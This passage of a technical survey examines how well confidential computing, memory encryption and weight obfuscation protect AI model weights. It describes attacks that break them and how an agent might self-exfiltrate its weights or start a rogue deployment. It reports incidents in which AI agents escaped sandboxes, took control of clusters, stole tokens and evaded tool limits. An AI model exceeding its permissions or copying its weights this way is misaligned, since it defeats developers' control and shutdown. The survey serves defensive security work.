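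*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1, reports that other manufacturers were behind NVIDIA in confidential computing in early 2026. AMD's Instinct accelerators could join a confidential virtual machine through an encrypted link but had no protected environment of their own. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had no published equivalent of NVIDIA's protection.

| Accelerator | Its own memory | Links between accelerators |
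|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | Plaintext behind access controls | Unencrypted |
| NVIDIA B200 | Probably plaintext behind access controls | Encrypted |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Not established |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Not established | Encrypted |
| AMD Instinct | No protected environment on the chip | Not established |
| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | No documented encryption | Not established |

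Confidential computing leaves data unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, whereas Breuer's approach keeps even the registers encrypted. On an H100, the accelerator's memory is also unencrypted, so the weights stay readable there for as long as the server runs the model.

A mistake is therefore more serious on an H100 than in Breuer's design. If an access check fails, or a flaw makes the inference program send out the wrong part of memory, an intruder gets readable weights instead of ciphertext. Both designs require trust in the chip and its manufacturer.

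### The effect on speed

Computing on plaintext keeps the arithmetic at full speed. The delays come from encrypting what moves between chips. Two studies from June 2026 measured the loss of throughput, the amount of work completed per second, on servers with Intel TDX:

| Study | Model | Accelerators | Workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four B200s | Generating text | About 1.5% |
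| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | Generating text | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Two in-house models, 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One H200 | 128 tokens in and 128 out, one request at a time | 62.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One H200 | The same, in batches of 64 | 35.0% |

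Much of the difference probably comes from software. The processor runs the accelerator by sending it commands, each of which must cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid found that protection raised the time for one command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. They also timed a stripped-down imitation of a language model that sent about 181 commands in each step of generation. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands so the accelerator could run them all from one instruction, each step took only 1.04 times as long.

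A small model such as Llama-3.1-8B finishes each step quickly, so fixed delays take up a larger share of its time. Processing more requests together spreads those delays across them, which fits the improvement Schambach and colleagues saw with larger batches. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 35 to 39 per cent on a single B200 with standard serving software, and less than 1 per cent after fixing the software. They work for Confidential.ai and probably have a commercial interest in low figures, but their explanation is consistent with both studies.

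Training is harder to speed up because the accelerators constantly exchange large amounts of data over encrypted links. Even so, the worst result in the table is a slowdown of about 2.7 times, compared with about 2,000 times for the homomorphic encryption in the previous section.

### What vendors exclude

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the system should stop a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory and an intruder from finding unencrypted weights on disk. It also has a list of things the system does not protect against:

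- malicious software that the model provider supplies, or flaws in the inference code;
- an application that logs its users' data;
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release;
- side channels;
- physical attack;
- an operator who turns the machine off or disconnects it.

The first two exclusions follow from the design. Hardware that gives the inference program the weights and prompts can't protect them from that program's mistakes. If the program writes prompts to an ordinary log, the host may be able to read them there, however well the processor encrypts its memory.

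Schambach and colleagues point out that many cloud services manage their workloads with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a session with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The researchers' system releases secrets only to the application and prevents the virtual machine's operating system from copying the application's memory. NVIDIA's design disables interactive logins.

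The tokenizer attack described earlier exploits a side channel, and the accelerator has others. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's system encrypts the contents of messages to the accelerator but leaves some information visible, including the messages' timing and the state of the queues they wait in. NVIDIA turns off the accelerator's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal more. None of the work discussed here has recovered a large model's weights through these side channels, but an observer could still collect and study the exposed information over time.

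NVIDIA defends against what it classes as basic physical attacks, such as a recording device on the link between processor and accelerator, but not against sophisticated ones. That falls short of what the research organization RAND recommended in 2024 for models that powerful states might try to steal. According to elsiejang1, RAND wanted the protected environment to resist physical attack, to create and keep its own encryption key for the weights, and to run only audited code that can't output the weights. RAND noted that the accelerators then available did not meet the first requirement.

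### HyperTheft: learning weights from repeated ciphertexts

The processors in these systems generally encrypt main memory deterministically. In 2024, Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, described the calculation as:

```
m = T(a)
c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m
```

Here v is the value, a is its address and c is the ciphertext. T turns the address into a mask m, P encrypts with the secret key, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ. The mask makes the same value look different at different addresses, but nothing changes from one write to the next. With invented ciphertexts:

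```
write 5 to cell A     91d4
write 8 to cell A     c35a
write 8 to cell A     c35a
write 8 to cell B     07be
```

The repeated ciphertext c35a reveals that the second and third values were equal. A neural network writes intermediate results to the same cells many times, and these results depend on its weights. The software loads the weights before the run and doesn't rewrite them, so repeated ciphertexts give only partial, indirect information about the weights.

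That makes exact recovery impractical. Earlier attacks had shown that one to five wrong numbers among about 10 million can ruin a network. Yuan and colleagues instead looked for different weights that would do the same job. They trained a network on records of repeated ciphertexts from their own networks. Given a record from the target, the trained network produced weights for a substitute.

The attacker needed to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the network classified inputs or predicted a number. They didn't need to submit queries or know the network's structure. To copy a network with several classes, the method built a separate yes-or-no substitute for each class.

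Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which scored between 77 and 97 per cent on tests of the target model's task. Guessing would score 50 per cent on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the substitutes had clearly learned something, but the weaker ones would be poor replacements. The recovered weights also made it easier to tell whether an item was in the target model's training data.

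The result is weaker evidence about large language models, because the targets had millions of parameters, not hundreds of billions, and they classified inputs or predicted numbers instead of writing text. Yuan and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already had an accurate record of the ciphertexts. The attack requires observing ciphertext, but on an H100, intermediate results mostly stay in the accelerator's memory, where the host can't see them in any form. The attack as described would therefore reach only the parts of a model that use main memory.

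Yuan and colleagues built on a known weakness. In 2021, researchers showed that repeated ciphertexts could expose cryptographic keys, and AMD then published a bulletin about the problem. AMD also advised programmers on how to limit the leak in sensitive software, and noted that a malicious hypervisor or someone monitoring the memory connections could exploit it. On the affected chips, an AI agent in control of the hypervisor could therefore collect the record without physical access to the hardware.

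Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's later Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory. In its response to *SNPeek*, a separate study of side channels, AMD points to this feature but still says that SEV-SNP does not promise to prevent the techniques in that study.

### BadRAM: two addresses for one cell

A memory module reports its size to the processor when the computer starts. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* describes how researchers in Birmingham, Leuven and Lübeck made a module report a false size. Suppose a module has 8 cells, numbered 0 to 7, but claims to have 16. The processor will also use addresses 8 to 15, which have no cells of their own, so address 11 may lead to the same cell as address 3.

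The processor controls access by address. It can block the host from address 3, where a confidential virtual machine keeps its data, and still let it use address 11. If both addresses lead to the same memory cell, the host can reach that cell through address 11.

This is the reverse of hardware aliasing. Breuer's compiler would not help, because it works only if different addresses never lead to the same cell.

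The extra address doesn't give the host the virtual machine's key, so the host can read only ciphertext there. But it can overwrite that ciphertext or restore an older version. Deterministic encryption makes restoring old data more dangerous because the processor decrypts it normally and can't tell that it is out of date. The university says the attack could expose sensitive data, while AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates it as a medium-severity threat to integrity alone.

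AMD says an attacker can get in through physical access, control over firmware updates, or full privileges on a machine whose memory module doesn't lock its settings. The last route matters for AI containment because it doesn't require anyone to be at the machine.

AMD released firmware for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors that checks for duplicate addresses at startup. The attestation report now shows whether the processor has completed this check, so a model owner can require the check before releasing a key. The same researchers later reported another attack that needs physical access to the motherboard. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says the company plans no fix because that attack is outside the published threat model.

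### TEE.fail: forging the attestation

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked attestation itself. In 2025 they placed a probe between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts.

Intel's processors also use deterministic memory encryption. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the basic attack as compiling a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts, which works when the data has few possible values. Chuang and colleagues used repeated ciphertexts to recover an Intel-certified key used to authenticate a processor's attestation reports. The machine had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status.

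With that key they could sign a report for software running without any protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran accelerator workloads unprotected while passing NVIDIA's checks. A model owner who relied on those checks would have sent the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. An H100's memory protection would not have helped, because the attacker could have decrypted the weights before they reached the H100.

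Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors with Ciphertext Hiding turned on. The feature hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a probe on the memory connections. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though its programmers wrote that code to do the same steps whatever the key.

Intel confirmed that the work applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, and repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how the memory encryption works on current chips. The weakness therefore remains, and some blockchain services that relied on attestation now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors they know are in one.

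That is a sensible precaution, but it requires trusting the building's security and staff, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for that trust. An AI agent that controlled the host only through software would need a person to install the probe.

### What would one-to-many encryption change?

If the processor produced a new ciphertext each time it wrote a value, HyperTheft would lose the information it relies on, and the dictionary used in TEE.fail would stop working, even for someone with a probe. An observer could still follow the access pattern.

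NVIDIA already encrypts the link to the accelerator. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each message uses the same key with a different starting number, so identical messages look unrelated once encrypted. Both ends count the messages, so if someone resends an old one, it no longer matches the receiver's count and decryption fails. A tag attached to each message also reveals any change to its contents.

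Memory is harder because a program can return to any block at any time, so the processor needs the current count for every block. A simple design with an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block would need 125 gigabytes of counters per terabyte of memory. The processor would also have to protect the counters, or an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but could apply it to only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection to reach a terabyte on servers.

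New ciphertexts alone would not have prevented BadRAM, because they don't stop anyone from overwriting a cell or restoring its old contents. Preventing the attack requires working access controls, or counters and tags that let the processor detect the change. Encrypting main memory differently also would not protect plaintext inside an accelerator.

This kind of one-to-many encryption would not cause hardware aliasing, because it changes the data but not the addresses. Breuer's processor encrypts both. Only exact repeats of a calculation produce the same ciphertext on that processor, so an attack like HyperTheft should reveal much less than it does on today's servers. The processor is weaker against tampering, because its design includes no check to detect an old ciphertext put back in its original place.

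## Has scrambling a model's weights kept them secret?

Scrambling a model's weights has mostly failed to keep them secret. Confidential computing needs an accelerator with built-in protections, which phones, cars and older servers generally lack. Researchers have tried scrambling as a cheaper alternative for models that run on someone else's device. A small trusted execution environment on the main processor holds a secret, and an unprotected accelerator does most of the arithmetic on scrambled weights. Many of these schemes move weights to secret positions, which makes this approach the closest thing to hidden addresses that anyone has tried on real models.

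### Mask, offload, restore

When a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, each row of the matrix produces one output. (Most of the papers below write the matrix the other way round and speak of columns.) Suppose the matrix has two rows, and the scrambling swaps them:

```
original weights        scrambled weights
1  2                    3  4
3  4                    1  2
```

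With inputs 5 and 6, the original rows give (1 × 5) + (2 × 6) = 17 and (3 × 5) + (4 × 6) = 39. The accelerator has only the scrambled weights, so the device gets the same answer in three steps:

1. Mask: the protected part adds secret noise to the inputs, here 2 and 1, and sends out 7 and 7.
2. Offload: the accelerator multiplies these by the scrambled weights and returns 49 and 21.
3. Restore: the protected part swaps the results back to 21 and 49, then subtracts 4 and 10, which leaves 17 and 39.

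The original weights produce the 4 and 10 from the noise alone. The noise hides the inputs, and the secret row order is supposed to hide the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an early system, Slalom, that masked only the inputs. Later systems also scrambled the weights by shuffling the rows, multiplying each row by a secret number, or adding something to it. The protected part also handles the lighter steps between multiplications, such as activation functions.

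Restoring the result has to take less arithmetic than the original multiplication, or the protected part could do the multiplication itself and send nothing out. This rules out the most obvious secure design, which is to add an independent random number to every weight. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that this would hide the weights well, but removing its effect would take as much work as the offloading saved.

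### Scrambled rows keep their direction

Shuffling and scaling take little computation, but they leave the direction of each row unchanged. The row 3, 4, for example, can be drawn as an arrow that goes 3 steps across and 4 steps up. Doubling the row gives 6, 8, an arrow twice as long that points the same way. Moving the row to another place in the matrix doesn't change the arrow's direction either.

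In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed that this is enough to undo the scrambling if the secret model is an adapted version of a public one. Companies often fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on their own data, and this barely changes the directions of its rows. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions, fine-tuned rows were on average 0.0006 away from the public rows they came from and 0.80 away from the next closest. An attacker can therefore find a scrambled row's original position by matching it to the public row closest in direction.

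Wang and colleagues tested five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet) on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the three smaller models, they put at least 99.98 per cent of the rows back in the right place. They then corrected the lengths by training the copy briefly on answers from the original model, using less than 1 per cent as much data as its owner had. These are some of the results, with the accuracy of the attacker's copy in each case:

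| Model and task | No protection | Five scrambling schemes | Public model and the same data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, sorting images into 100 categories | 92.8% | 86.8–89.9% | 44.1% |
| BERT-Base, judging whether a review is positive | 91.9% | 90.4–91.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT2-XL, the same | 95.0% | 94.7–95.2% | 67.0% |

For the largest model, the scrambling made almost no difference. Earlier researchers had usually tried a cruder attack, training a copy directly from the scrambled weights. That did little better than guessing, which is probably why the schemes looked safe. TSQP tried to train the secret model to differ from the public one, but large differences made it less accurate.

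### A repair that lasted a year

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions of the rows of weights. Before shuffling, it adds a different multiple of one secret row to every row. Correcting for this takes little computation because the protected part needs to work out the effect of only one extra row. With ArrowCloak, the attacker's copy was only about 10 per cent more accurate than one made without the scrambled weights. GPT2-XL ran 3.6 times as fast with ArrowCloak as it did entirely inside the protected environment.

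A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Everything ArrowCloak adds points in the same direction, so the additions leave a strong pattern across the whole matrix. Once Liu and colleagues found and removed this pattern, the rows matched the public ones again. They recovered at least 99.92 per cent of the positions in each of six tests. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to more than 99 per cent of inputs. The calculation took less than 12 seconds for BERT-Base and required no queries to the secret model.

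ArrowCloak came with a mathematical argument that recovering the weights was as hard as "learning with errors", a lattice problem that many encryption systems rely on. Liu and colleagues found that the argument only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in a form that resembled the lattice problem. A proof would have to go in the other direction and show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the lattice problem.

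Adding more secret rows weakens the attack. With 512 secret rows, in a model whose rows are mostly 768 numbers long, the copy agreed with the original only 48 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, no better than chance. But correcting for 512 rows takes about as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications inside the trusted part.

Zhou and colleagues showed that other schemes share ArrowCloak's weakness. They reduced seven published schemes to combinations of four operations: shuffling rows, scaling them, altering a few individual weights, and adding mixtures of a few secret rows. Their attack worked on all five schemes they tested and on a combination of all four operations. The copies it produced averaged about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for the unprotected weights and 63 per cent for copies made without the scrambled weights.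 One of the five was LoRO, which Xiong, Sun and colleagues had designed to fix a statistical weakness in earlier work.

Some schemes change their secrets regularly so that an attacker can't build up information over time. Zhou and colleagues compared the successive scrambled versions, so each change gave them more information. They also propose a new scheme that mixes rows together more thoroughly. It reduced the copies' accuracy to 62 per cent, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it is secure in general.

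All these attacks need a public model related to the secret one. When Liu and colleagues compared a scrambled GPT-2 with a separately trained version instead of the one it came from, they recovered only 0.09 per cent of the positions. A developer that trains its models from scratch and never publishes them is therefore much less exposed to these attacks.

### Noise that repeats

A second weakness, in the masking step, affects even models with no related public model. The protected part has to calculate the effect of the noise. In the two-by-two example, working out the 4 and 10 takes four multiplications, as many as the original calculation.

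In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a 128-token prompt with fresh noise each time. With a common shortcut, it took 3.6 seconds.

The shortcut is to prepare a few noise patterns in advance, store their effects, and mix them in new random proportions each time. The mixtures are less varied than they look. If the only prepared pattern is (2, 1), the noise might be (4, 2), (6, 3) or (20, 10), but the first number is always twice the second. An observer can therefore cancel the noise by subtracting twice the second masked input from the first. For inputs of 5 and 6, the result is always 5 − 2 × 6 = −7.

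With two inputs, that reveals only one fact about them. The layer that Saini and colleagues attacked in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 inputs, and the noise came from just ten patterns, so it concealed very little. They simulated a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, with an attacker who controls the device and can choose what goes into the masking step. Recovering the secret order for one layer took:

| Model | Time per layer |
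|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored 82.34 per cent on a set of school maths problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer had to wait for the protected part.

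Preparing more patterns only made the attack take proportionally longer. Space also limits their number, because a protected area of 128 megabytes, typical of some older designs, can hold at most about 56 for this model.

The same kind of reuse undermined an integrity check. SOTER and TSQP mix test inputs with known answers into the real work to catch an accelerator that returns false results. They build the tests from a small fixed set, and Saini and colleagues found that an attacker could learn to recognize them. An attacker who controls the accelerator could then return correct results for every test and falsify the rest.

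The attack depends on the shortcut. Fresh noise would have prevented it, but would have made the wait for the first word 52 times as long. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off across the field, with schemes that offer security guarantees being slow and efficient ones being insecure. There is less reason to accept a slow or insecure scheme on servers, because NVIDIA's protected accelerators add less than 7 per cent overhead for most language-model queries, according to *From Models to Services*.

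### Would Breuer's method fail in the same way?

Breuer's compiler also moves data around and adds secret numbers to it, but the attacks above probably wouldn't work on it as long as the encryption held. In the scrambling schemes, the accelerator calculates with readable numbers, so the scrambling has to preserve relationships that the calculation needs, and the attackers used those relationships. An observer of Breuer's processor sees only ciphertext, with no arrows to compare and few of the repeats that HyperTheft relied on.

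Chaotic compilation can also give each weight its own random offset beneath the encryption. This is similar to the independent random mask that Zhou and colleagues considered secure but too resource-intensive. It is also resource-intensive here, because each weight needs its own instructions, which take up at least 20 times as much memory as the weights normally would. A loop would be much shorter, but it would apply the same constants to every weight, so the weights would have to share an offset.

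Hiding addresses without encryption would protect very little, because it scatters the weights around memory but leaves their values readable. It might be hard to put the weights in order from a copy of the memory alone, but someone who could also watch the program run would see it read a dense layer's weights in sequence.

### Obfuscation without encryption

*Safe and Chaotic Compilation for Hidden Deterministic Hardware Aliasing* sketches a proof that random offsets could hide what a program's data means even without encryption. Recent experience with AI may seem to count against this. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years for a single game.

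This shows that compiling a program no longer does much to conceal how it works. Breuer's argument is about data, so this doesn't refute it. Chaotic compilation doesn't hide a program's structure, and Breuer doesn't claim it does, so an AI system could presumably work out the logic of a program compiled that way too.

Games also suit AI agents because an agent can check its work automatically against the original, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains. Chaotic compilation would make that check less useful, because a correct reconstruction, compiled again, would have different constants and different values in memory. The agent could still check the sequence of instructions, but not whether it had the right data.

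Breuer's sketch also covers attacks by AI systems, but it offers no guarantee for 32-bit words. At that size, an attacker may be able to guess what the programmer probably meant, and AI seems to have become good at this, judging by the games. Guessing works less well for weights, because a weight has no name or purpose that would make one value more plausible than another.

Without encryption, a neural network would have a more basic problem, because its users know their own prompts. A user who knows that a certain input is 2 and sees 42 in memory can work out that the offset is 40. If the same compiled program then handles someone else's prompt, the user can subtract 40 from the value in the same place to recover the input. Compiling the program again for every prompt would prevent this, but that is impractical for a large model.

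Multiplication is worse, because it exposes the weights directly. The constants in Breuer's multiplication instruction have to cancel the offsets on both numbers it multiplies, or the product will be wrong. Without encryption, anyone who can read the program can read those constants. If one of the numbers is a weight stored as 1,203 and its constant is 1,200, the real weight is 3.

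## Would hidden or encrypted memory keep a model from its own weights?

If an agent took over the machine that runs a model, encrypted memory could keep the agent from getting the model's weights, as long as it couldn't also get the key. Hiding memory addresses would add very little protection. The danger is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control. A developer can shut down its own servers, but once the weights are elsewhere, it is unlikely to find and delete every copy.

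### The inference program

Neither hidden addresses nor encryption can keep the weights from the inference program, which needs them to run the model. The program's access doesn't let the model itself read the weights, because the model only produces the next token.

Confidential computing can restrict which program gets the weights, because the owner can release the key only to software that passes attestation. A slightly altered inference program could leak a little of the weights with every answer. An AI system may well have written part of that program, since *AI Security Priorities* puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at about half by early 2026.

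### An agent in a sandbox

Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and services they can use. An agent opens files by name, so hiding the memory addresses of the weights doesn't change what it can reach.

Encrypting the file that holds the weights helps more. An agent mistakenly given permission to copy the file would get ciphertext, unless the storage system automatically decrypts files for anyone allowed to open them.

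In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) combine permissions with encryption. Their system, Omega, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, because a separate machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start and a server can hold only about 500 such machines. AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, and Omega runs the agents at the least privileged level it uses. More privileged software checks their tool calls and messages against a policy. It also loads the weights into a service that the agents can query but not inspect.

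Omega uses encryption to keep the cloud company out, and privilege levels and sandboxes to keep the agents out. But it trusts each component after checking it, so it doesn't protect against an agent that compromises a component later.

Permissions and network limits were also the relevant controls in the cases that Anthropic reported in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction, and evaded a limit in its web-fetching tool. These actions all went through ordinary network connections, so encrypting the memory of Anthropic's machines would not have prevented any of them.

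### An agent that controls the host

An agent with full control of the host can change the permissions, so they no longer stop it. What it finds then depends on the hardware:

| Where the agent looks | Ordinary server | Confidential computing with an H100 | Breuer's processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Processor registers | Plaintext | Plaintext, but out of the host's reach | Ciphertext |
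| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | Plaintext, but out of the host's reach | No accelerator yet exists |

This assumes that the protections work, but the attacks described earlier show that they sometimes fail. If the protections do work, the agent can copy the ciphertext and send it anywhere, but the copy won't run without the key. The agent might still keep the ciphertext in case it gets the key later.

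Hidden addresses alone would not stop this agent, since the operator can read all of memory and any tables that show where everything is.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) accept this limit in *CloakLM*, which describes a system that hides where weights sit in an accelerator's memory. Serving software normally places a model's weights in one long run of 2-megabyte pages, so anyone who obtains a raw copy of the memory can read them in order. CloakLM scatters the pages at random, without using encryption or Breuer's compiler, and can move them again later, for example after every 1,000 inference steps. It updates the address tables each time so the inference program can still find its data. The researchers measured no slowdown during inference, but each reshuffle took 1.6 to 3 seconds.

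In the test of CloakLM, the attacker had a copy of the memory but not the tables, and knew the model's architecture and one correct answer. The attacker tried different page orders until the model reproduced that answer. This recovered 11 gigabytes of weights in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with CloakLM it failed to recover even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. A model of that size fills only 32 pages, but they can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> orders.

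An attacker might not need to try every order, though. The weights on each page are still readable, so an attacker might match the pages of a fine-tuned model to those of its public original, much as others did with scrambled rows. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret, and they exclude attackers who control the host or can read the tables. That exclusion would cover an agent that had taken over the host.

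### The argument over hardware encryption

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for far stronger security against self-exfiltration, including hardware encryption and many-key signoff. Many-key signoff requires several people to approve a sensitive action, such as moving a model to another network or changing the inference program. A single careless or dishonest employee would then find it harder to let an altered program through.

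One objection to hardware encryption is that it is unclear why it would help, since a model with full privileges on its machine could presumably get around any encryption the machine used. The chip also has to decrypt the weights at some point, or at least produce readable results, so whoever controls the operating system should be able to collect the weights or the results.

The best reply is that computers can now be built so that full privileges don't give full control. Many phones and game consoles start only software that the manufacturer has signed, and a key inside the chip decrypts the storage only for that software. An owner who manages to start a different operating system still can't read the old data. A confidential virtual machine works similarly. The host can stop it or destroy its data, but has no command that makes the chip reveal the key.

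The objection still applies if the agent takes over the software inside the protected area. A confidential virtual machine contains a whole operating system, and an agent with full privileges there could read the weights as easily as on an ordinary server. Hardware encryption also fails if the chip will decrypt data for anyone who asks, however well it protects the key. So the protected area should contain as little software as possible and accept only a few kinds of request.

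### Other copies, stolen keys and flawed code

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report also describes intrusions into its own research systems. Agents gained full privileges on one machine in those systems, then administrator control of a cluster. They also obtained access tokens for cloud services that manage permissions and secrets such as passwords and keys.

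OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their test tasks. The account of what they did inside OpenAI also comes from the company. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, covers the attack on Hugging Face in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

Encrypted memory would have helped with only part of this. If one of those machines had been running a model in a confidential virtual machine, an agent with full privileges on the host would have found ciphertext in that virtual machine's memory. But the tokens might have let the agent get around the encryption. If a service gives the key for the weights to anyone with a valid token, an agent with that token can decrypt a stored copy on any computer without reading the protected memory.

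Requiring attestation as well would prevent this, unless the agent's new privileges also let it edit the list of approved software.

Memory encryption also does not protect copies stored elsewhere. After the incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for the research model family involved into restricted storage. It removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying the checkpoints, which normally means encrypting them again under new keys.

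Even without a stolen key or a stray copy, an agent could exploit a flaw in the software inside the protected area. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and a compromise of any one can expose the weights. If there were 50 components, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 40 per cent. The July incident makes this more worrying, because OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown software flaws.

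### Using the model without reading its weights

An agent might not need to read the weights. The inference server answers any request with the right credentials, so an agent that has them can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows. A group of agents working without the developer's knowledge or permission is called a rogue deployment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed this risk for agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust if the company actively tried to shut them down. The models have improved since the assessment, which also predates the July incident.

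Memory encryption wouldn't prevent a rogue deployment. An agent in control of a cluster might start the approved inference program on more protected machines. Attestation would succeed because the chips and software would be genuine, and it doesn't show who started the program or why. The key-release service would also need to limit how many machines could receive the key and check that someone had authorized each one.

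Encryption would still be useful here. If the agent can use the model only on the developer's machines, the developer can switch them off once someone notices the rogue deployment, which isn't possible if the agent has a working copy elsewhere.

### Devices that never release the weights

Banks and other organizations already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, devices that use a key to sign or decrypt data but have no command to output the key. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module that would apply the same idea to a model's weights.

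Unlike a confidential virtual machine, the module would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions, so an agent would have much less to take over. One part of its memory would hold the weights, and software could write to that part only once. Another part would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs. The two would connect only through fixed circuits designed to stop weights from leaking into the second part, and an independent monitor would check that the chip was performing only valid operations. Hiding addresses would be pointless because nothing outside the module would send it a memory address.

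The experts consulted for the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and the secure weight module eighth. Some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI companies. The agenda discloses that Irregular could benefit from its recommendations.

Nobody has yet built the module. The agenda cites estimates of 18 months to four years just to make the hardware resist tampering by powerful states, and gives several years as the likely time for the complete device. Its suggested target of less than 10 per cent performance loss is therefore untested.

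A module that never released its weights would still release answers. An agent could use them to train another model to behave similarly, a process called distillation. *AI Security Priorities* suggests several ways to make this harder:

- return only the most likely tokens instead of the probability of every token;
- withhold the model's written reasoning;
- add a controlled amount of noise to the outputs;
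- watch for patterns of queries that suggest someone is copying the model.

These measures could also make the model less useful to legitimate users, and according to the agenda, the problem is unsolved for many uses of AI. The weights would stay in the module, but a good enough imitation might serve an escaping model almost as well.

### Limiting how much data can leave

The agenda's description of confidential computing also includes restricted input and output channels. One such restriction, a limit on the total data leaving a data centre, doesn't depend on which flaw an agent exploits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. A limit can let a model's answers out while blocking theft of its full weights because the weights are usually far larger.

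Suppose a trillion-parameter model generates 100,000 tokens a second for all its users, at four bytes per token. Its answers need a connection of 400 kilobytes a second. If an agent took over the whole connection, sending out the weights would take:

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 58 days |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 14 days |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes | 3.6 days |

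Legitimate users would get no answers during that time, so the developer would probably notice. An agent could instead use only a hundredth of the connection's capacity, but even the smallest version would then take almost a year.

The one-bit row describes a serious possibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes the idea of upload limits to Ryan Greenblatt and cites preliminary work suggesting that thieves could compress weights to about one bit per parameter. This assumes the thieves can repair the damage by retraining the model, which takes computing power and suitable data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. It also suggests making weights harder to compress and limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, although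 some of those machines may need fast connections to work together.

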